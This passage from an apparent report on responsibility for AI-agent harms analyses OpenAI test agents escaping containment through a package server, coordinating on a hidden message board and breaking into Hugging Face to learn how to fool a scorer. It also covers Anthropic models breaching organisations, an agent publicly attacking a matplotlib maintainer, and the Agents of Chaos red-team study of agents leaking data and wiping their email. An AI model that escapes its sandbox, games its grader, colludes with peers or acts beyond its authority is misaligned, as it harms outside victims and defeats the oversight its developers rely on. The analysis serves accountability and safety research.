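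The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Many had impossible tasks, because nobody could have exploited the vulnerability they were supposed to use. While looking for another way to pass, some agents discovered that they could leave notes for each other on a server that supplied their software packages.

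About 1,200 agents used this server as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. They also found ways to reach the internet through the server. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, in which they obtained passwords, private data and source code.

The agents had quickly worked out how to calculate the flags, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended vulnerability. Most seem to have attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool this scorer. METR's software examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period and classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, but METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up a check of the transcripts, so the agents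 could have passed by submitting the flags.

In its technical report, published the same day in August, OpenAI puts more weight on a simpler motive, that the agents were looking for the answers online. Either way, there is no sign that they wanted to damage Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis, saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

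The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Another decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted anyone.

This is a much stronger example of composite agency than the cardboard purchase, and the best candidate in this report for the description "the system acted". One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others gave up their own chance of passing so that the group could learn about the scorer. Yet people had decided how many agents to launch, how long they could run, what they would find on the network and who would monitor them.

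### What OpenAI's staff knew beforehand

The agents had started leaving each other notes in May, during training. The table shows what OpenAI says its staff learned after that and how they responded.

| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report mentions no response |
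| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym agents, which were using the package server as a message board and as a route through the network | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 5 July | The package server had crashed, and responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it | They took it offline, rebuilt it and closed the holes they had found |
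| 7 July | Leaders in charge of incident response still did not appreciate what the message board meant | OpenAI restarted its cyber tests |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to evidence that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face | Staff stopped ExploitGym and told Hugging Face |

The attack took place between the dates in the last two rows. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced three days later that someone had broken in, without knowing who. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned who had broken in when its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

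Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. That is fair, but some of the decisions behind the attack are much easier to defend than others.

### Decisions that contributed

Switching off the filters was reasonable in itself, because a developer that wants to know whether its model can break into computers has to let it try, and learning this before release protects the public. But the decision made it more important to contain and watch the agents.

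OpenAI could have monitored its agents more closely. It already had software that checked models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it used this software mainly on agents that wrote code for its own staff, not on research tests. OpenAI now says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The test was meant to show what the models could do, and a monitor that only raises an alarm wouldn't have prevented that, so the test's purpose can't explain why there was no monitor. Perhaps the reason was cost, or perhaps nobody thought of it.

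The containment depended heavily on the package server. OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for it, which let them write files that other agents could read. Giving each program only the access it needs is one of the oldest rules in computer security, and OpenAI's report calls it a core fundamental. Following this rule did not require foreseeing that agents would create a message board. But the agents also used flaws in the server software that its developer, JFrog, did not know about. After OpenAI removed the shared credential, the agents left messages in the names of folders they created.

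The impossible tasks were a more avoidable problem. ExploitGym had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible, and METR reports that its creators put the share at 30 to 40 per cent. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own tests, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI could not easily have removed every impossible task, because a task that no model has solved may just be very hard. But it could have given agents a way to report that a task was impossible, and perhaps some credit for being right.

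Training also made the attack more likely. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward. When OpenAI later reviewed the training, it found that agents had probed their surroundings for shortcuts more and more often as training went on. OpenAI's staff could have looked for this trend during training, even though it is hard to catch every case in a very large training run. Researchers have known for at least a decade that models find unintended ways to earn rewards, and OpenAI was deliberately making this model more persistent.

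People outside OpenAI also contributed to the attack. Some Hugging Face users had left their credentials where anyone could find them, including 14 in a single public dataset, and Hugging Face's own software had weaknesses. These lapses do little to excuse OpenAI, just as an open window does little to excuse a burglar's employer.

### Were any of the decisions culpable?

The decisions of 27 June and 7 July look worst, because by then staff had more than a general reason to worry.

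On 27 June, the responders knew that agents in this test were communicating through an unapproved channel and using the server to reach other parts of the network. They apparently didn't know that agents had gained administrator control the day before. Pausing the test would have delayed some research, but that delay was minor compared with the risk. By the standard used for the Francis Scott Key Bridge, the responders could foresee that agents might get out of their enclosure, and pausing the test was an obvious precaution.

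It is harder to judge whether the person who gave the advice was blameworthy. Security staff deal with many alerts, and misbehaviour during a hacking test may have looked like the test working as intended. OpenAI's report doesn't say what instructions the on-call staff had, whether they had the authority to stop the test themselves, or whether anyone had told them what another team saw in May.

The decision to restart on 7 July is the hardest to excuse. Two days earlier, responders had found that the server meant to help contain the agents was under someone else's control. They rebuilt the server, removed the shared credential, blocked the routes they knew about and reported the vulnerability to JFrog. In most companies this would count as a competent repair.

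But the repair closed only particular holes. The agents had shown that they could find holes no one knew about, so a careful person would have expected them to look for another. The earliest agents in METR's data began running at about nine in the evening on 7 July, and OpenAI dates the first successful connection to the outside internet to six minutes past midnight. For 12 days, nobody at OpenAI detected what followed.

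OpenAI might reply that no one person had the whole picture. One team saw the message board in May, the on-call staff saw it in June, and the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand its importance in July. If so, the company had the knowledge that blame requires, though perhaps no individual in it did. This is the problem of many hands within a single firm. It is a better excuse for the leaders than for the company, which could have made it somebody's job to combine such reports. Unlike X, Y and Z, the people involved had a common superior who could have assigned that job.

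The public record therefore supports reasonable confidence that OpenAI is answerable for restarting the test and that it took less care than its own information called for. The record is not enough to determine which of its employees, if any, deserve criticism.

### Who checked OpenAI's account?

There is good independent evidence of what the agents did, but not of what the people did. METR used AI agents to help it read about 1,300 transcripts and the message board. But the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation, its planned remedies and the training that produced the behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked for an analysis of only 7 to 13 July. METR gives the agreed start date as 26 June but says that virtually everything it read dated from 7 July or later. Almost everything known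 about the on-call advice of 27 June and the reasons for the restart therefore comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says nothing important was removed beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that, while drafting, it worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It stands by its conclusions, which are easier to trust because it was open about this.

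OpenAI's report also deserves some credit for including its most damaging fact, the advice of 27 June, which a company that wanted only to protect itself could have left out. But even an honest company can give an incomplete account of its own mistakes, especially when its lawyers are involved in the investigation, as OpenAI's were.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted AI companies to give a neutral investigator the same access and editorial independence that the NTSB has. When the NTSB investigated the *Dali*'s collision with the bridge, neither the ship's operator nor the Maryland Transportation Authority could decide which weeks the investigators would study. METR itself wants wider investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these could take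 months and would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work.

### The pauses that followed

OpenAI disabled ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the internal model on 25 July. It has since restricted what its test agents can reach and extended its monitoring. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they receive a serious alert about it and can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also plans to specify who must respond to misbehaving agents and who may decide to stop them. This plan closely resembles Thompson's remedy for the problem of many hands, and suggests that these roles were unclear before.

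Larger pauses came later. In August, OpenAI said it had suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it announced a much broader pause covering training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the broader pause to an agent that had evaded network restrictions during training on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

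These pauses show that OpenAI could stop its agents when its leaders chose to, so it can't plausibly claim it lacked control in June. They don't prove that it should have paused everything then, because its staff learned a great deal from the attack. The September incident is more awkward for OpenAI, because by then nobody there could call an agent's escape onto the internet a surprise. The remaining question is whether the new precautions were as good as they could reasonably have been.

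### Misconfigured tests and a late warning

Like OpenAI, other developers ran tests that reached real victims. Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed breaches during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency reported in July that three Anthropic models had broken into three organisations during security tests going back to April. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic later halted its external security tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

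The word "misconfigured" suggests that a person made the mistake, because an agent doesn't usually configure its own test. If someone tells an agent to attack whatever it finds on a network, and someone has left that network connected to the internet, the agent can harm strangers while doing exactly what it was asked. The human contribution is simpler here than in the Hugging Face case. Checking that a test network is closed is a routine precaution, and the harm it prevents is easy to describe beforehand.

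That makes carelessness likely, but it doesn't show who was careless. When developers share a testing contractor, one mistake by the contractor can affect all of them, and a developer and the contractor may each assume that the other has checked the connection. Duncan and Havens made this sort of assumption about the walkways in Kansas City. A developer that hands its test to a contractor still decides to run a dangerous model in it, so it should at least ask how the contractor knows that the network is closed. An investigator would need the contract, the configuration and the messages between the two companies, not just the developer's own announcement, to divide the blame any further.

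In the case of Australia's Medicare portal, people decided after the event to delay telling the Australian government about it. Developers control when they report an incident, however unpredictable their agent is. A short delay can be justified if staff need to find out whether their agent was involved. It becomes harder to justify once they know enough for the affected organization to start protecting itself, which is usually long before they understand everything. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and the public a day later, so a quick warning is possible even in a complicated case.

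### The agent that attacked a volunteer

Large companies with security teams ran all of those tests. In February 2026, an anonymous person caused harm with far fewer resources. That person ran an agent on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to accounts, files and tools and lets it work unattended for long periods. The agent offered a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, rejected it because the project required human involvement in contributions and had set aside this easy task for newcomers.

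As Shambaugh described on his blog, the agent then looked into his past work and published a post attacking him by name. The post accused him of prejudice and suggested he felt threatened by AI. The agent later posted an apology.

The operator eventually came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator said they had not asked for the attack or read it before it appeared. But the agent's instructions encouraged it to hold strong opinions and not to back down when challenged. The operator had let it publish without approval, seldom supervised it, and left it running for days after the attack. The operator had also switched it between models from several companies, so none of those companies could see everything it was doing.

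Anyone who tells an agent to stand its ground and gives it a blog can foresee that it may insult someone in public, even though nobody could have predicted that this agent would pick on Shambaugh. Reading its posts before publication would have been an easy precaution. If the operator's account is true, this was careless, and leaving the agent running afterwards was worse. If the account is false, the operator may have asked for the attack and would be more to blame. Nobody has been able to verify the account. The operator also avoided most of the duty to answer for the attack by staying anonymous, since Shambaugh could read the explanation but could not easily question the person who gave it.

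The developers of the models and of OpenClaw contributed less directly. A model that refused to write personal attacks on private individuals would have prevented this one. But the developers did not know about the operator's instructions, which seem to have made an attack more likely.

### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents like this one behave. The research was under way at the time of this case, but its results came too late to warn anyone, including the operator. The team set up six OpenClaw agents, four running on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could use email, the chat service Discord, stored files and a command line. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

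The report describes 11 cases in which something went wrong and five in which agents resisted or corrected each other. The researchers wanted to find out what could happen, not how often, so the proportions mean little. The participants were also trying to cause trouble, and most knew far more about how to do it than an ordinary user would.

In the first case, a researcher called Natalie told an agent a secret and asked it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent belonged to her colleague Chris, who had not given it a tool for deleting email. After Natalie pressed it, the agent proposed wiping its whole email set-up. She approved this twice, and the agent went ahead. It could no longer use its email, but the message was still on the email provider's server.

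In another case, an agent refused to reveal a social security number when a researcher asked for it directly. When he asked for the email containing it, the agent sent him all of it, including the number and bank details. Agents also ran commands for people who had no authority over them, and one gave a stranger a list of 124 emails.

Shapira and colleagues use "responsibility" to mean the accountability of people and institutions, and distinguish three roles. The provider trains the model, the owner configures the agent and grants its permissions, and non-owners talk to it. Each contributed to the lost email. The provider had produced a model that would take drastic action to please whoever was asking, Chris had given it the power to do so, and Natalie had insisted. Shapira and colleagues also ask who is responsible for a leak, the person who requests private information or the one who built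 an agent without safeguards, and deliberately leave the question open.

For the leak, the answer may depend on the sense of the word. A person who tricks an agent into handing over someone's bank details is plainly to blame, just as the fraudster is in the cardboard purchase. The owner can still be answerable for letting strangers talk to an agent that can read private email. According to Shapira and colleagues, models can't reliably separate instructions from other text, so no provider can promise that its model will obey only the agent's owner. Providers should make this limitation clear to owners, and owners who know about it have less excuse for granting broad permissions.

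Responsibility for the lost email is less clear. Natalie was testing the agent with the group's consent, the damage was small, and Chris reinstalled the software. But suppose a customer had made the same request of a company's agent in good faith. She might reasonably assume the company wouldn't let its agent do anything disastrous at her request, and most of the responsibility would then fall on the company.

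The study also has some evidence that groups of agents can be safer than single ones. When Natalie asked two agents to move some files, one complied and the other refused. They later discussed the request, and the agent that had refused persuaded the other to be more careful. The Hugging Face agents also vetoed some of each other's plans, including one to email the owner of a private dataset. So connecting agents isn't always a mistake, and a designer can't fairly be blamed just for connecting them.

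### Does "rogue AI" hide the maker?

News reports often described these events as the work of rogue AI, and Fortune used the phrase for the Hugging Face attack. Some people complain that it hides the maker's role. A rogue employee betrays an employer that did nothing wrong, so calling an AI rogue can lead readers to see OpenAI as a second victim.

Companies can produce the same effect without using the word. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models were "operating under reduced safeguards" when they broke out. Readers who don't already know that OpenAI reduced the safeguards have to work it out. Thompson made the same criticism of the sentence "information was not shared".

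The phrase is useful for telling people that the agents went beyond anything their developers had asked for, which is true and alarming. "OpenAI hacked Hugging Face" would hide that and wrongly suggest that someone at OpenAI had ordered the attack. A longer description avoids both mistakes: OpenAI restarted a test after agents in it had taken over a server, and agents in the restarted test then broke into Hugging Face.

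## Who feels responsible, and who gets blamed, when machines share the work?

If calling an AI "rogue" leads people to blame its maker less, companies and their staff have a reason to delegate to machines the actions they don't want to be blamed for. Economists and psychologists have tested whether delegating an action reduces the blame for it, first with human delegates and then with machines.

### Passing an unfair choice to someone else

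In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four. Each group had 20 points, which could be split equally or divided so that the first and second students got 9 each and the other two got 1 each. The first student could either make the choice or have the second student make it. One of the other two could then give up a point to take up to seven points away from the rest of the group. Bartling and Fischbacher used these punishments to measure whom the students held responsible.

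In the main version, which had 144 participants, Anna lost 4.27 points on average if she chose the unfair division herself. If she made Ben choose and he picked the unfair division, she lost 1.31 points and he lost 3.96. The students in Anna's position seem to have expected this, since 17 per cent delegated the choice when nobody could punish them and 56 per cent did when somebody could.

The punishers were not obviously too lenient. About 60 per cent of the students in Ben's position chose the fair division, so by delegating, Anna gave the others a reasonable chance of getting 5 points. But she could have guaranteed them those points, and when Ben was unfair, she gained exactly as much as he did.

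In another version, Anna could leave the choice to a die that had a 40 per cent chance of picking the unfair division. She lost 2.98 points if the die picked the unfair division and 4.64 if she chose it herself. Leaving the choice to a die therefore reduced her blame, but by less than leaving it to a person did.

People may be blamed less for a bad result when they delegated the task to an algorithm rather than to another person. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), participants solved ten logic puzzles, knowing that the score used would affect another participant's pay. Each could use their own score or delegate the task, either to another person or to an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The participant whose pay was at stake could then reward or punish them. When the delegate did well, it made no difference whether it was a person or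 an algorithm. When the delegate did badly, people who had relied on an algorithm were treated significantly more leniently than people who had relied on another person.

The experiments involved different kinds of failure, which may be why this result seems to conflict with the one for the die. Ben, unlike a die, could be selfish, so the punishers had someone else to be angry with. In the puzzle experiment, the delegates only made mistakes. Perhaps people expect a manager to know when a colleague is bad at puzzles, but not when an algorithm is.

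### Cheating through a machine

People may also behave worse when they delegate to a machine. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes 13 studies, with more than 8,000 participants, that Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. In one task, participants saw a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. Some reported the number themselves, while others had a machine do it.

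| How participants reported the roll | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported it themselves | 95 per cent |
| They wrote rules saying which number the machine should report for each roll | About 75 per cent |
| They chose examples of honest or dishonest reports to train the machine | About half |
| They set a goal on a scale from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 12 to 16 per cent |

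Someone who writes a rule has to spell out the lie, such as by telling the machine to report a two as a six, while someone who sets a goal can get the same result without mentioning a false number. Rahwan says that AI creates "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions". This is plausible, but these figures measure what people did, not how responsible they felt. Some participants may also have thought they were allowed to choose "maximize profit" because it was at one end of the scale they were given.

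The manager who asked the agent to cut the cost of cardboard by a tenth also set a goal. She wasn't trying to cheat anyone, but a manager who hoped for illegal savings could have typed the same words. As in the imaginary Volkswagen case, an investigator would need to know what she expected the agent to do.

Köbis and colleagues also compared how people and language models respond to instructions to cheat. In the die task, people carried out fully dishonest instructions 42 per cent of the time and GPT-4 did so 93 per cent of the time. In a tax-reporting task, the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. An employer who gives an employee a dishonest order runs a real risk that the employee will refuse. That risk was much smaller with these models, though newer ones may behave differently. A person who replaces employees with such a model removes people who might have stopped a fraud, so it would be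 odd if this made that person less responsible.

*The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people who worked beside a virtual agent that could act said they felt less responsible for the outcome, even though their brain activity suggested they were tracking their own actions more closely. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study in which people who trusted a self-driving car more were less likely to stay alert enough to take over. Most respondents accepted that they would be responsible, but their sense of agency had no significant effect on whether they intended to take control in an emergency. People can therefore sincerely accept responsibility for a machine and still not watch it.

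### Blame for drivers, users and developers

Awad and Levine (2020) studied how people divide blame between a driver and an automated car. Participants read invented stories in which a car killed a pedestrian while two drivers shared control, one driving and the other monitoring. In some stories, the car was on a safe course until the monitoring driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed the driver who swerved, whether it was a person or a machine.

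In other stories, the car was heading for the pedestrian and neither driver steered away, so both had made a mistake. In a study of 786 Americans, participants rated the human driver about 17 points higher than the machine for blame and causal responsibility, on a 100-point scale. They also rated the machine lower when its partner was a person. When one machine drove and another monitored it, the average rating was 68, but a machine monitored by a person got 57 for the same mistake.

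When Awad and Levine showed realistic newspaper articles to their best sample, 2,000 people representative of the US population, the gap between person and machine was much smaller, at 2.6 points. They worry that juries will be too lenient towards carmakers and suggest that federal rules may be needed. A difference of 2.6 points is weak evidence that juries would get many cases wrong, though there may be good reasons for such rules.

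Other researchers found no difference in how people blame humans and machines. *Who's to Blame*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies with 628 participants, using stories about driving, medicine and the military in which a person and a machine each acted independently. In the first two studies, participants blamed whichever one had broken a rule, the person or the machine.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) looks at AI agents specifically. British and American participants read about an AI and a person who together caused a bank hacking, then rated each one's blame from 0 to 100. The table gives the average ratings.

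| What happened in the story | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person told the AI to make money by hacking banks | 87 | 47 |
| The person told the AI to make money, and it decided to hack banks | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decided by itself to seek money and to hack banks | 49 | 73 |
| The AI told the person to make money by hacking banks | 87 | 57 |
| The AI told the person to make money, and the person decided to hack banks | 94 | 26 |

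Participants mostly blamed whoever had decided on the hacking, but they blamed a person who made that decision more (94) than an AI that made it (74). They also gave the user 49 points of blame for a crime the AI had thought of by itself. Perhaps they thought anyone who uses such a system takes a risk with other people's money, or perhaps they just avoided the bottom of the scale.

Two further studies are more relevant to long chains of agents. In one, Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the story who had either skipped security tests or ignored their results. In both cases, participants considered the developer an important cause, and they rated the user's causal role lower than when the story didn't mention a developer. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed.

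In the other study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two programs, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user had still only asked for money, but average blame for the user fell from 50 to 28. The two studies recruited participants separately, so part of the difference may come from who took part. If the effect is real, readers of a report on the cardboard purchase might blame the manager less when it describes three agents than when it describes "the retailer's AI", even though she did the same thing.

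### Why blame isn't proof of responsibility

The manager's conduct is the same however many programs a report mentions, so if that number changes how much people blame her, their blame is a poor guide to what she deserves.

*Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) describes an even clearer case, a variant of the Zurich experiment in which Ben could choose only between two unfair divisions. Anna still escaped some of the punishment by delegating to him. People punished Ben more than when Anna made the unfair choice herself, even though he had no way to be fair and so did not meet the control condition for responsibility for the unfairness.

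Blame can also depend on who announces a decision. In *Shifting blame*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision maker or a spokesperson tell people how much money they would get. When blame could be shifted, people punished both of them more if the spokesperson delivered the bad news. A company that uses a spokesperson to absorb criticism may therefore bring more of it on both the decision maker and the spokesperson, even if the spokesperson had no part in the decision.

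Feier and colleagues say that punishment can lack any ethical justification, so their results alone don't settle moral questions. Widely shared judgements still have some value as evidence. If nearly everyone thinks that a person who orders a hacking is worse than one who only asks for money, a theory that denied this would need a good argument. But such a judgement is weaker evidence if it changes with irrelevant details of the story.

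The experiments are more useful for predicting what people will do. If customers, journalists and jurors go easier on those who delegate to machines, some people will delegate for that reason. The researchers told participants exactly what each person and program had done, but in a real case much of the dispute is about those facts.

### The moral crumple zone

Ben's position in Oexl's experiment is close to what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the system and its builders. The idea raises an objection to insisting on human responsibility.

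25. After a serious harm, people want to punish someone, and a program is not a suitable target.
26. The easiest person to find is usually the one who was operating or supervising the program when it failed.
27. That person often had too little knowledge or control to prevent the failure.
28. So the more firmly people insist that some human is responsible, the more often they will punish the wrong human.

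Premise 25 draws on the philosopher John Danaher, who uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish someone but nobody deserves the punishment. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, people there attacked self-driving cars and harassed their passengers, who had nothing to do with her death. Feier and colleagues see this as a possible example of the gap.

In March 2018, an automated Uber car hit Elaine Herzberg as she was crossing a street in Tempe. According to Awad and Levine, neither the car nor its back-up driver detected her in time. The car's software identified a need to brake a few seconds before the collision, but the car didn't brake, and the driver braked too late. Press coverage focused on how distracted the driver had been. A county prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal charges, and when Awad and Levine published their study in 2020, it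 was still unclear what would happen to the driver.

If the driver was distracted, premise 27 is doubtful in this case. The driver's job was to watch the road and take over when the software failed, and an attentive driver might have stopped the car. Being distracted would be a real failing, however badly other people had done their jobs.

But people at Uber controlled other things. They had put the car on a public street and were relying on a person to catch its mistakes. Someone had also decided what the car would do when its software detected a need to brake. And it is foreseeable that a person who watches a car drive itself for hours will stop paying attention, especially if it usually drives well. An investigator should therefore ask what Uber did to keep its drivers alert and why the car didn't brake by itself, questions the prosecutor's decision doesn't answer.

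The driver could deserve some blame and still be a moral crumple zone, absorbing blame that other people deserved. The Missouri court avoided this problem after the Hyatt collapse by asking whether each engineer had done his own job, so blaming Duncan did not excuse Gillum.

Premise 28 is a good warning about where investigations tend to stop. It would count against human responsibility only if people had to choose between blaming the nearest human and blaming nobody, and usually they can look further. Even if the driver is the wrong person to blame, they need separate evidence before blaming someone else.

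### Approving more than anyone can check

Companies often try to keep a person responsible by having someone approve their agents' actions. Suppose the retailer responds to the cardboard fraud by hiring a clerk to approve every payment. The agents propose 300 payments in a seven-hour day, so she has 84 seconds for each, but checking whether a supplier has ever delivered anything takes ten minutes. She therefore looks only for a matching order and the word "verified", which Y's agent attaches to any firm with a valid registration number. A few months later, she approves a deposit to another shell company, and this time the log names her as the approver.

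Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that something similar happens when people approve computer code written by AI agents. As agents produce more code, reviewers eventually can no longer understand what they are approving, and they start relying on signs such as whether the code passed its automated tests. Adding more tests gives reviewers more reassuring signs but no more time, so it can make the problem worse. Romanchuk and Bondar call the result a responsibility vacuum, in which nobody has both the authority to approve a decision and the capacity to check it.

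If agents make *n* decisions a day and each takes *t* minutes to check, reviewers can check them all only if *n* × *t* is no more than the minutes they have. The clerk would need 300 × 10 = 3,000 minutes a day, and she has 420. She couldn't check every decision however diligent she was, so it would be unfair to blame her for missing one fake supplier.

However, whoever gave her the job could have done the same arithmetic. The retailer could have hired eight clerks, told the agents to propose fewer payments, or asked her to check only new suppliers. If 15 of the 300 payments went to new suppliers, checking those would take two and a half hours, and she could glance at the rest. Romanchuk and Bondar call the vacuum a structural property of such systems, not a defect in how people follow the process. That may be true, but people chose the structure, and someone could have changed the number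 of payments that one clerk had to approve.

Romanchuk and Bondar's own remedy supports this. They suggest making people responsible for whole batches of decisions, or for the system, instead of for each decision. The retailer's finance director, for example, could answer for how many fraudulent payments get through in a year. She wouldn't know which payments they were, but like Hilbert's dice manufacturer, she could estimate the number and decide whether it was acceptable.

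Time is only part of what a supervisor needs. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary laboratory work properly. They give the agents tasks such as running an analysis or plotting a graph, then examine the results and the agents' logs. Sometimes an agent seemed to have completed a task, but when they looked more closely, they found that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data.

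Passi and Singh conclude that a person can supervise an agent effectively only under four conditions. The retailer's clerk meets none of them well.

- **Knowledge.** She needs to understand what the agents can and can't do, but nobody has told her what "verified" means.
- **Observation.** She needs to see what the agents did, but her screen shows only the order, the invoice and the label.
- **Control.** She needs to be able to change what the agents do, but she can only accept or refuse a payment.
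- **Intervention.** She needs to act before the harm happens, and she has 84 seconds.

When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users, "you're always in control". Passi and Singh object that pause and approve buttons give users control only if they can tell when to press them. They add that a reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because people get complacent. The back-up driver in Tempe may have had the same problem.

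The laboratory's staff are experts who were looking for mistakes, and they could examine the logs after the agents had finished. Ordinary users have less expertise and often less time, so the difficulties that Passi and Singh describe are probably worse outside the laboratory. But people don't need to follow an agent's work as closely when they can test the result independently. A retailer, for example, doesn't need to know how an agent chose a supplier if they can easily check that the supplier exists.

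Passi and Singh want the companies that build and deploy agents to share the work of oversight. Builders should make it easier to see how an agent reached a result, and deployers should give supervisors the time, training and authority to act on what they find. Both would have to accept some delays, though not at every step.

### Should responsibility follow control, knowledge and benefit?

A common reply to the crumple zone objection is that people are more responsible for a harm the more they could have done to prevent it, the more they knew or could easily have found out, and the more they gained from the activity that caused it. This sensibly makes the clerk less responsible than the managers who designed her job. She had little control and little knowledge, and she earned the same wage whether the payments were good or bad. The managers could have changed the job and done the arithmetic,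 and they saved seven salaries by doing neither.

The rule also explains why Anna shouldn't be let off too lightly. She could have guaranteed a fair division, she knew that Ben might be unfair, and she received 9 points when he was. Ben deserves blame too, because he chose freely. But the students took three times as many points from him as from her, though both had gained equally. So people's judgements don't follow the rule closely, and a company that adopted it would have to resist blaming whoever acted last.

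Of the rule's three parts, control and knowledge are the usual conditions for blame, while benefit is a better reason for making someone pay. A pensioner whose fund owns shares in Z profits a little from every payment Z's agent makes, but it would be absurd to blame her for the shell company. If Z earns money from fast payments and a few of them inevitably go wrong, though, it seems fairer for Z to bear the cost than for the victims to, even if nobody at Z was careless. Benefit can also be evidence about blame, since someone who profits from a fault has a motive not to look for it.

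People can also deliberately reduce their own control or knowledge, as the founders of bZeroX did when they handed over their platform. The rule should therefore count the control people had when they decided to delegate, and the knowledge they could have gained with reasonable effort. A company can't transfer control by making its customers sign a contract that says the customers are responsible for whatever the company's agent does.

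A harder problem is that control, knowledge and benefit may belong to different people. Y could have changed the check on suppliers, Z's risk officer knew about earlier frauds, and X earned a fee on the order. The rule gives a reason to question all three companies, but no way to weigh Z's knowledge against Y's control. Turning such reasons into shares of blame may require a formal measure. If nobody had enough control and knowledge to deserve blame, the rule implies that nobody should be blamed, which is better than blaming the clerk. Someone may still have to compensate the retailer and explain what happened.

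The rule is easier to apply before harm occurs, because a company can still change who has control and knowledge. If the retailer wants its clerk to answer for payments, it should tell her what "verified" means, let her hold a payment without asking permission, and give her ten minutes to check each new supplier. If it won't, it should replace her name on the approvals with the finance director's.

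## Can a company defend itself by saying that the AI acted on its own?

A company could tell a court that its AI made a decision and that nobody at the company is responsible for it. Air Canada came close to arguing this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case in British Columbia.

Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. This was wrong because the airline did not accept claims after the journey, as explained on a page the chatbot linked to. Air Canada refused to pay, arguing that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

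Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and he called this remarkable. In his view the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the company was responsible for everything on it. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

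The defence that Rivers rejected can be set out like this.

29. The AI produced the harmful act, and nobody at the company chose it.
30. So the act was the AI's and not the company's.
31. A company is not liable for what someone else does.
32. So the company is not liable.

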